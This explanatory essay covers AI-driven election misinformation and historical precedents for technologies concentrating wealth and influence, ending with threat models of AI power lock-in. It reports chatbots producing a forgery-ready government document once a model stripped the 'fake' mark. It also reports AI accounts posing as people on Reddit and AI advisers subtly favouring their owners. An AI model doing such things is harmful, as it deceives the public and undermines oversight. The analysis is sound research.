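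Campaigns that tell the truth also struggle to persuade voters. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable US voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. These experiments studied ordinary advertising, so they don't rule out larger effects from a shocking lie or from the chatbot conversations discussed earlier. But given these results, a few extra fake images are unlikely to swing a national election.

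In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues similarly judged that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. They were more worried about the future, and thought this use could grow as models improve.

### What the missing evidence could mean

The low counts in the table mostly cover fakes that someone noticed. A fact-checker may spot a strange hand in a picture, but an article rewritten by a language model can look like any other. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may be missing many entries. Another list of deepfakes from the 2024 elections has 133 entries, though collection began in September 2023.

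Simon and Altay agree that researchers need much better data, but argue that large effects would have left traces, such as a gap between polls and results. This is a good argument against a shift of ten points. A shift of half a point would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error, even though it could decide a close election. Simon and Altay also conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

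People outside social media companies are also losing some of their ability to look for foreign influence operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about these operations. Social media companies know which accounts saw a post, but outside researchers usually don't. A fall in reports of foreign operations after 2025 could mean fewer operations or fewer people looking for them.

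The technology has also changed since 2024, and *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns against assuming that year's calm will last. That is a reason to keep measuring, but a lack of data isn't evidence that AI has secretly been changing elections.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on the production of AI-made misinformation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site's operators mostly copied articles word for word from other outlets. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one about an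 article's cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. Wack and colleagues used those months as the baseline because output had dropped just before the switch, and comparing with that low would have exaggerated the increase. The site also drew on a wider range of sources. Previously, it needed articles that already had the right slant, but AI could add the slant to a neutral report or translate an article from Russian state media. The operators also used AI to score articles by importance, presumably to choose which to rewrite.

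To test quality, the researchers had 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators had therefore increased their output without making the articles noticeably less convincing. They may also have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

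The survey doesn't show how many people would have read the articles if nobody had paid them to. DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and they think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real. AI may therefore have contributed most by making the source of the false stories look respectable.

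### What AI companies report

AI companies can see operations that outsiders miss, because the operators use their products. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operators used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the articles, and legitimate outlets published some of the articles. Using real outlets is one way to overcome the shortage of attention, because they already have readers and a reputation.

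These reports are limited as evidence because a company sees what an operator asked its model to write, but usually not how many people read or believed the result. It also can't see operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The reports therefore provide only a minimum count of operations and little evidence of their effects.

A large audience is weak evidence that an influence operation worked, as the Russian operation during the 2016 US election shows. It employed 400 people, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

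### Accounts that pose as people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could remove some of the limits on the 2016 operation. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts posted similar messages at similar times, which helped companies find them. Each account in a swarm could have its own slang, interests and daily routine.

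The swarm would influence people mainly by faking agreement. If nine independent people are each right 60% of the time, the majority of them is right about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to pay attention when many people agree. But if one operator runs all nine accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. A swarm could also have effects without persuading voters, by harassing a journalist until they stopped posting or by filling the web with text for chatbots to learn from, as the Pravda network described earlier seems to do.

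Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms rank posts and respond to fake accounts. They don't report any case of a swarm changing an election.

The closest thing to a field test took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

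Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that no user said they suspected AI had written them. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment, users and Reddit objected strongly, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Unlike most persuasion studies, this one didn't pay people to read the arguments. It is good evidence that AI accounts can pass as people in a real community, but weaker evidence that they can persuade. Many human comments are quick replies that were unlikely to earn a delta, users of this forum have asked for counterarguments, and a delta doesn't show that someone still holds the new view a week later. The researchers also didn't make the accounts pretend to agree with one another, so the experiment didn't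 test a swarm.

To counter swarms, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for coordinated accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. Users could also choose to hide or label posts that probably came from a swarm. The researchers expect attackers to adapt, for example by imitating the patterns of real grassroots movements. Platforms also have a reason to ignore swarms, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

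### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. If a real video shows a politician's misconduct, the politician can claim that it was made with AI. That claim is more plausible to people who think that one in four damaging videos is fake than to people who think that one in 1,000 is.

In 2024, people claimed that real photographs of large crowds greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the crowd wasn't reflected in the side of her plane. The plane was at an angle that didn't reflect the crowd (Atlantic Council, 2024). Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs, so the claim was easy to disprove. A similar claim about a recording of a private conversation would be harder to disprove because there would be no such witnesses.

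Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The statement increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but had little effect when it was shown on video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was common, so people may now be more willing to doubt video too.

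Simon and Altay consider the risk real but doubt that AI adds much to it, since politicians could always deny the truth and loyal supporters have always been willing to believe them. They also describe a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people trust all kinds of media less, even after they learned that the deepfakes were fake. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore do harm if they leave people suspicious of everything.

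### Do labels and provenance marks work?

A label marks content as made by AI. A provenance mark is information in the file, sometimes invisible, that records where the content came from. Both depend on somebody knowing that AI was involved, and neither shows whether the content is true.

Labelling content as AI-generated has modest effects. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made people slightly less likely to believe a headline, whether it was true or false. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans a message about a policy and told some of them that AI had written it. Most of those people believed the label, but the message persuaded them as much as it persuaded the others. People can therefore know that AI wrote a misleading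 argument and still be persuaded by it. A label may also reduce trust in an honest campaign that uses AI to translate a speech.

Detection can work well when a company knows which generators to look for. By its own figures, Deezer's detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, that means missing about 180. But music generators aren't built to evade Deezer's detector, whereas a propagandist might try to avoid detection.

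Chatbots are much worse detectors. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested major chatbots on election misinformation in 2026. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots often called AI-made images real, including images they had created themselves. They handled claims better, disputing every election conspiracy theory the testers raised, even when pressed repeatedly. But half of their answers contained a factual error or a bad citation.

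The same tests showed how easily a mark can be removed. One ChatGPT model refused to make a fake Department of Homeland Security document, but offered one from the "Department of Hypothetical Security" that it would mark as fake. The testers gave that document to another ChatGPT model, which removed the mark and put in the real department's name within seconds.

Since August 2026, California has required AI companies to put a provenance mark in the images their tools generate. The law doesn't require a mark that other companies' tools can read, so ChatGPT may not recognise one from Google's Gemini. Norden would like a common standard. That would help people check images from the main commercial products, but anyone could still make an unmarked image with an open-weight model or put a false caption on a real photograph.

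## Did earlier technologies concentrate wealth and opinion, and did it last?

Modern AI is too new for us to know whether the advantages it creates will last, but earlier technologies have a long history. Factory machines, the telegraph and broadcasting each gave a few people far more money or influence, in some cases for generations. Many of these advantages eventually shrank, sometimes because employers and armies needed ordinary people.

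### Wages in the first factories

Britain industrialised first, so it has the longest record of how machines affected pay. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, while the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10% a year to over 20%. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

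Allen explains the pause and the recovery by the supply of capital. New technology let each worker produce more, but only with more machines, buildings and city housing. These were scarce, so their owners earned more. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all investment came from landlords and capitalists. As their incomes rose, they invested more, and by the middle of the century the country had enough capital for wages to rise with output.

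This explanation works only if machines are poor substitutes for workers. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution was about 0.2 in 1810. Put into the formula for income shares used earlier, that gives:

capital income ÷ labour income ∝ (capital ÷ effective labour)^(−4)

Suppose better technology lets the same workers do 10% more while the amount of capital stays the same. The ratio of capital income to labour income rises by 46%, and capital owners who started with a quarter of all income end up with about a third. If capital later grows by 10% too, their share falls back to a quarter.

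### The dispute over the data

Economic historians disagree about the size of the gap between output and wages. Crafts (2020) collects the main estimates for 1780 to 1840 in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

| Measure | Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen's published figure | 46% |
| Output per worker | Crafts' correction of that figure | 39% |
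| Output per worker | Newer data on national output | 38% |
| Real wages | Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages | Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages | Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages | Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark, who uses a different price index and thinks output grew more slowly, finds no gap. Allen replies that Clark overestimates national income around 1800 by relying on rents for newly let property, which were higher than average rents when prices were rising. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages*, use the pay of workers hired by the year, because day wages don't show how many days people worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these wage series to Feinstein's.

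Crafts accepts that living standards lagged behind output but rejects Allen's claim that labour's share of income fell from about 60% to about half. Factory goods such as cotton cloth became cheaper relative to the things workers mostly bought, so a weaver's pay might buy no more bread yet cost the employer the value of much more cloth. Labour's share depends only on the cost to employers, and by that measure Crafts finds it was 56% in 1800, 59% in 1840 and 60% in 1860. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but land rents fell from 22% to 8.5%, so industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landlords.

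Even on Crafts' figures, workers' real earnings rose by less than 12% in the 50 years to 1820, while output per worker rose by 16%. The population was also growing about three times as fast as before, and Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

Slow technological progress was a large part of the problem. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830, and it had its largest effect nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Crafts concludes that this period is not a precedent for a rapid, labour-saving shock. The British record is therefore good evidence that workers can wait decades for their gains, but it is a weak guide to what happens when machines improve very quickly.

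### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show who lost most. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Machines had replaced many spinners, but people still had to weave all the cheap yarn by hand at home. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their pay peaked in 1805 at 276 pence a week, nearly four times its 1770 level.

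Then factories adopted the power loom. By 1830 handloom weavers' weekly pay had fallen back to its 1770 level of 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Automating one stage of production had made workers at the next stage more valuable, until machines could do their work too.

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he had changed his mind, and wrote that machinery could hurt workers and that nobody would need labour if machines could do all the work. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' protests probably influenced him.

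Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers benefit from automation when it also creates new tasks for people, and when workers have enough power to demand a share of the gains. British workers had little power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In 1819 the authorities violently broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester, now known as the Peterloo Massacre. New tasks for workers became widespread only after about 1850.

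### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are a more recent test case, with better data. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For example, if carmakers everywhere add ten robots per thousand workers, an area with half its jobs in car factories has an exposure of five. This method avoids blaming robots for job losses at a local factory that bought them because it was already in trouble.

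Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. An earlier version of their paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points and 0.25% to 0.5%. Losses were larger in the areas exposed to robots, at 0.39 points and 0.77%, according to MIT Sloan. The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods.

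*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found a different effect in Germany, where new service jobs fully made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Workers already in the factories tended to keep their jobs, and most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market. Total employment can therefore hold up while starting a career becomes harder. Hiring also seems to have slowed for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI.

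Across many countries, robots have a small average effect on employment and wages. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combines 644 estimates of the effect on employment and 195 of the effect on wages. It finds almost no overall relationship, but worse results for the United States and for manufacturing. *Robots and wages*, which combines 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, also finds an average wage effect close to zero. It reports that researchers who study the United States seem to favour results that show negative effects, so American losses may be smaller than the published estimates suggest.

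The studies conflict less than they appear to, because robots can seriously harm a region that depends on a few factories without lowering average pay across a continent. But these robots did a narrow range of physical tasks, and people who lost factory work could look for service jobs, many of which AI may also automate.

### Western Union and the Associated Press

In the American telegraph industry, one company's control of the network strengthened another company's control of the news. Western Union bought its two largest rivals in 1866 and became the first company to dominate telegraphy nationwide. A telegraph network became more useful as it reached more towns, and a second line along the same route cost nearly as much as the first, so a newcomer needed a lot of money to compete.

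The Associated Press (AP), a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news, was one of Western Union's largest customers. Under their agreement, AP used only Western Union's lines, and Western Union gave AP favourable rates and stayed out of the news business. This kept rival telegraph companies from winning AP's business and made rival news agencies pay more to send their stories. AP's members could also block competing newspapers in their own cities from joining, which left new papers there without the country's main source of national news.

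The 1876 presidential election between the Republican Rutherford Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden is the usual example of what such power could do. On election night, the Republican Daniel Sickles telegraphed party leaders in four undecided states and urged them to be vigilant, according to the historian Hoogenboom. Early the next morning, John Reid, managing editor of the *New York Times*, told Republican headquarters that AP dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes. More telegrams followed, and then party agents carried money to the states where officials were still counting. American Heritage reports that these officials threw out enough counties' votes to give Hayes a majority, which was 45 votes in Florida. Hayes became president by one electoral vote.

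Democrats tried bribery too. Tilden's nephew negotiated to buy electoral votes, and Congress used the coded telegrams from those negotiations as evidence in an 1878 investigation, according to HarpWeek. Copies from Western Union's files had also reached the press.

Western Union and AP allegedly worked to elect Hayes. An account on WordHelp describes Hayes as Western Union's man and says both companies wanted him in office. It adds that he was a close friend of William Henry Smith, a senior figure at AP. In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu goes further, saying that Western Union secretly gave Republicans access to Democrats' telegrams during the dispute.

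The companies had the means and probably a motive, but that doesn't prove they did it. Congress had obtained many of the telegrams by subpoena in early 1877, so the later leak could have happened without Western Union's help. Even if the allegation is true, Hayes also needed local officials to throw out votes and a special commission to accept the result. The case is better evidence that a communications monopoly can read its customers' private messages than that it can choose a president. AI companies now hold a similar store of such messages.

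Western Union largely kept its hold on the telegraph market, and in 1943 it bought its last large competitor. But the telegraph became less important as people switched to the telephone, which Western Union had agreed to leave to the Bell company in 1879. AP's power over newspapers declined as other agencies grew, and in 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled that its members could not use the membership rules to shut out competitors. By then, AP had held some form of this advantage for about 80 years.

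### Printing and the Church

Printing weakened the Catholic Church. Before about 1450, copying a book by hand took weeks or months, and the Church employed or trained many of the people who could do it. A printer could produce hundreds of copies of a pamphlet in days, so critics of the Church, such as Martin Luther, could reach readers faster than bishops could respond.

In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Presses may have gone to cities that were already rich, literate and open to new ideas, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press, to predict which cities had one. Printers spread from Mainz, and Rubin assumed that distance from it affected a city's religion only through printing. That assumption is open to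 doubt because Luther's Wittenberg was also in Germany.

Printing spread power partly because no single owner controlled it. Merchants could easily afford a press, though it was expensive for a craftsman. Germany was divided among many rulers, so a printer banned from one city could often work in another. Where governments could license printers, as in England until 1695, they kept much more control over printing. Many people can run open-weight AI models, as many could run presses, but only a few manufacturers make the chips these models need.

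### How hills and channel numbers measure persuasion

It is hard to measure how much a radio station changes opinion, because people choose what to listen to. If a station's listeners are more extreme than their neighbours, the station may have changed them, or it may have attracted people who were already extreme.

Researchers can use hills to separate the two explanations. Suppose two similar villages are 30 kilometres from a transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. Neither village chose its reception, so if the villages with a signal later differ from those without one across many such pairs, the broadcasts probably caused the difference. The method fails if the hill also affects the village in another way, such as by making it harder to reach by road.

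*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compares places with better and worse radio reception to estimate how broadcasts affected support for the Nazis. Until January 1933, the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with better reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January and took over the broadcasts, and by the election five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis. It then helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the propaganda was most effective where antisemitism had long been common, and it backfired where antisemitism had been rare.

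### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. Yanagizawa-Drott compared prosecutions for genocide violence in villages with and without reception, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the violence, to the station. RTLM caused more militia violence through its influence on neighbouring villages than through its direct effect on villages with reception. *Propaganda and Conflict*, an earlier version of the study, found that full radio coverage raised violence in a village by 65% to 77%, with smaller effects where more people could read.

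In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, Gordon Danning questions whether the broadcasts caused listeners to take part in the violence. Danning argues that people within range of a station don't necessarily listen to it, so researchers need to know who owned radios and what they listened to. If very few people in the villages with reception listened to RTLM, the hills must have affected violence in some other way, such as by slowing the militias' travel.

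Interviews with perpetrators also suggest that radio played a limited role. The political scientist Scott Straus found that only 15% named radio as a key influence on their decision to kill, according to The EastAfrican's *The media's role in Genocide Against Tutsi is still contested*. Killers may not know or admit what influenced them, and someone recruited by a neighbour who had heard RTLM might not mention radio. Even 10% of a genocide is an enormous harm, but 10% and 15% are both far from the popular view of Rwanda as a textbook case of radio sparking genocide, which Straus describes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. Schools, churches and officials had also spread hatred of Tutsi for years, so RTLM's influence doesn't show what a station could do without that preparation.

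### Fox News

Cable companies in the United States added the conservative channel Fox News at different times. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared votes in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which got the channel between its launch in October 1996 and the November 2000 election. After they adjusted for differences between the towns, whether a town had Fox News seemed largely a matter of chance. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in towns without it.

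Fox News persuaded an estimated 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the size of the audience was uncertain, and the same number of extra Republican votes means a higher rate of persuasion if fewer people watched.

A small effect can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of about six million. If just one Florida voter in ten lived in a town with Fox News, and the channel raised the Republican share in those towns by 0.4 points, it would have brought Bush about 2,400 votes.

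In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affected voting. People watch low-numbered channels more, and local cable companies assigned the numbers for reasons that had little to do with politics. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

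Martin and Yurukoglu also modeled how viewers choose channels and change their opinions. Their model implies that without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been 0.5 points lower in 2000, 3.6 points lower in 2004 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The later figures are less certain because they depend on the model's assumptions, and other channels might have attracted the same viewers if Fox News hadn't existed. Still, a channel that people watch for years may have far more influence than a short experiment can detect, which is a reason for caution about the social media studies that changed people's feeds for three months and found no effect.

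### What reduced these advantages

| Advantage | What reduced it | Did this depend on a need for ordinary people? |
|---|---|---|
| British employers' gains while wages lagged | More capital, then unions, votes and schooling | Largely |
| Very unequal wealth before 1914 | War, high taxes and wider property ownership | Partly |
| Western Union's network | The telephone | No |
| AP's control of national news | Rival agencies and antitrust law | No |
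| The Church's influence over books | Many printers under rival rulers | No |
| Nazi radio and RTLM | Military defeat | Partly, because armies needed soldiers |
| Fox News' influence on votes | Competing media have limited it but not ended it | No |

Real earnings in Britain grew slightly faster than output per worker between 1830 and 1860, according to Crafts' figures. Most working men still couldn't vote then. Reforms gave many of them the vote in 1867 and 1884, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Votes and unions therefore can't have started the recovery in wages, though they may have kept it going. Employers' growing demand for workers is a better explanation.

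Unions also depend on that demand. A strike at a cotton mill cost the owner money because the machines stopped when the workers left. Schooling depends on it less directly. Allen notes that literacy and schooling barely rose during the Industrial Revolution, when factories had little use for educated workers. England didn't begin setting up a national system of elementary schools until 1870, partly because politicians thought industry needed them.

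Wages recovered long before wealth became more equal. Thomas Piketty estimates that the richest 1% in Britain still owned around two-thirds of private wealth just before the First World War. Their share then fell for decades. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments imposed very high taxes on the rich mainly because of the two world wars. Once the state had forced ordinary men to fight, voters could say that the rich should make a comparable sacrifice. This case for taxing the rich would be much weaker if machines did most of the fighting.

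A government may extend the vote because it fears unrest, and people can riot even without jobs. But governments also give way when repression becomes too costly or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that could replace soldiers and police would remove part of that limit on repression.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

The British recovery is the most reassuring precedent, but full automation would undermine it more than any other because the recovery depended on machines needing workers. The precedent remains useful if AI leaves some essential tasks to people.

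Speed is another difference. Steam engines took most of a century to transform the economy, so many people could adjust by choosing a different trade from their parents. The handloom weavers, who never regained their old wages, are a closer match for workers whose skills lose value within a few years.

The comparison with radio and television fails for a different reason. Everyone in range of RTLM or Fox News received the same programme, so opponents could record, complain about and answer it. A chatbot can tell each user something different in private, and researchers have no equivalent of the hills that blocked RTLM's signal, or of Fox News's channel number, to help them separate the people it reached from those it didn't. But people can switch chatbots more easily than a Rwandan village could get another radio station, and they can ask a chatbot for the other side of an argument.

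Competition and antitrust law don't depend on companies needing workers, so they could still limit the power of AI companies in an automated economy. But they worked slowly against earlier monopolies. Western Union's most important competition came from the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell had developed outside the company, and the Associated Press kept its restrictive membership rules for decades before a court struck them down.

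## Could these advantages become permanent?

Western Union and the Associated Press kept their advantages for generations but eventually lost them. An advantage built on AI could last longer if it kept producing further advantages and no outsider could interrupt this process. Some evidence supports several steps of the process, but nobody has shown that all of it is under way.

### When a loop runs away

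Suppose a company gains an extra $1 million in profit and spends a tenth of it on lobbying, and each dollar of lobbying adds $5 to its later profits. The first million then brings in another $500,000, which brings in $250,000, and so on. If each unit of advantage yields g further units, the total is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is below 1

In this example g is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the $1 million eventually becomes $2 million. If each dollar of lobbying added $9, g would be 0.9 and the total would be $10 million. When g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

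The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured g for AI. A real g would also change over time, for example as the company ran out of tax breaks to ask for. Still, the formula shows that small changes matter a lot when g is close to 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. One weak step can also limit the loop's growth. If each dollar of lobbying added only $1, g would be 0.1 and the million would grow to about $1.1 million.

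*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports the closest thing to a measurement. The evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI sped up development. This is evidence that the research loop exists. To estimate g, we would also need to know how quickly further improvements become harder to find. And if competitors got the same boost, Anthropic's lead wouldn't have grown.

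### The conditions for lock-in

A runaway loop isn't enough for lock-in, because a court or parliament might still step in. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for what they call extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that owned half the world's compute but served every customer and obeyed the courts would meet only the first condition.

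Stead and Hobbs describe five ways in which power could become entrenched:

- Leaders use loyal AI systems to carry out their orders, so they no longer depend on the generals, officials or executives who could remove them.
- Ordinary people lose the leverage that came from their work, spending and military service.
- One country or company gets so far ahead in AI that no rival can challenge it.
- AI systems preserve a leader's values after the leader has died or society has changed its mind.
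- Societies come to depend on AI systems that they can't replace.

80,000 Hours explains how the economic and informational routes could combine. A company that grows rich from AI can buy political influence. It can also keep its activities secret, or supply AI advisers that subtly favour its interests. People who don't understand what is happening can't organise to stop it, so the company grows even richer. Economic or informational power could also help someone seize a government by force. Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which route matters most, and the organisation says interference with people's understanding is the least studied.

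### From money to political influence

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) describes concentrated wealth in the United States as both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. He thinks this loop existed before modern AI, and he expects AI to do more harm in today's United States than it would have done in the more equal America of the 1950s. The strength of the loop depends on how much influence over policy the rich can buy.

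The best-known study of that question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five well-off Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the well-off and of interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

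Critics reply that the two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page respond that people have no real influence if they get what they want only because richer people want it too.

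This dispute matters for AI because the well-off people in the study were at the 90th percentile of income, a group that includes many professionals who live on their salaries. If AI raised the income of capital owners and cut professionals' pay, the two groups would probably agree less often. The study also provides little evidence about billionaires, who are too few to show up in ordinary surveys.

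### The AI industry's midterm spending

The US midterms of November 2026 were an early test of what the AI industry's money can buy. Most of this money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

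Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not have gained a friendlier lawmaker.

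These defeats are weak evidence that AI money has no influence. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Republicans lost heavily across the country and that under 0.5% of voters in a poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The industry also mostly avoided close races in the general election. Shortly before the November vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly into races whose outcome was in doubt, but that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

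A high win rate would be just as hard to interpret. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a candidate who would win anyway doesn't change the result, but it may earn that lawmaker's goodwill. White adds that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a lawmaker drops a bill to avoid becoming a target, the groups' money has influenced policy without changing any election result.

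The donors seem to have doubted the returns. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If companies stop spending because it doesn't pay, this loop has a g well below 1. Lobbying may work better because it attracts less attention from voters.

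### Governments that need people less

Political influence might also shift without anyone buying it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and content.

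These advantages could become permanent without anyone planning it. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to cheaper competitors that replace theirs with AI, and a government that protects its workers from automation may fall behind other countries. As wages shrink, the government collects less in wage taxes, depends more on taxes from AI companies, and worries more about offending them. Citizens can still vote, but politicians have fewer other reasons to listen to them.

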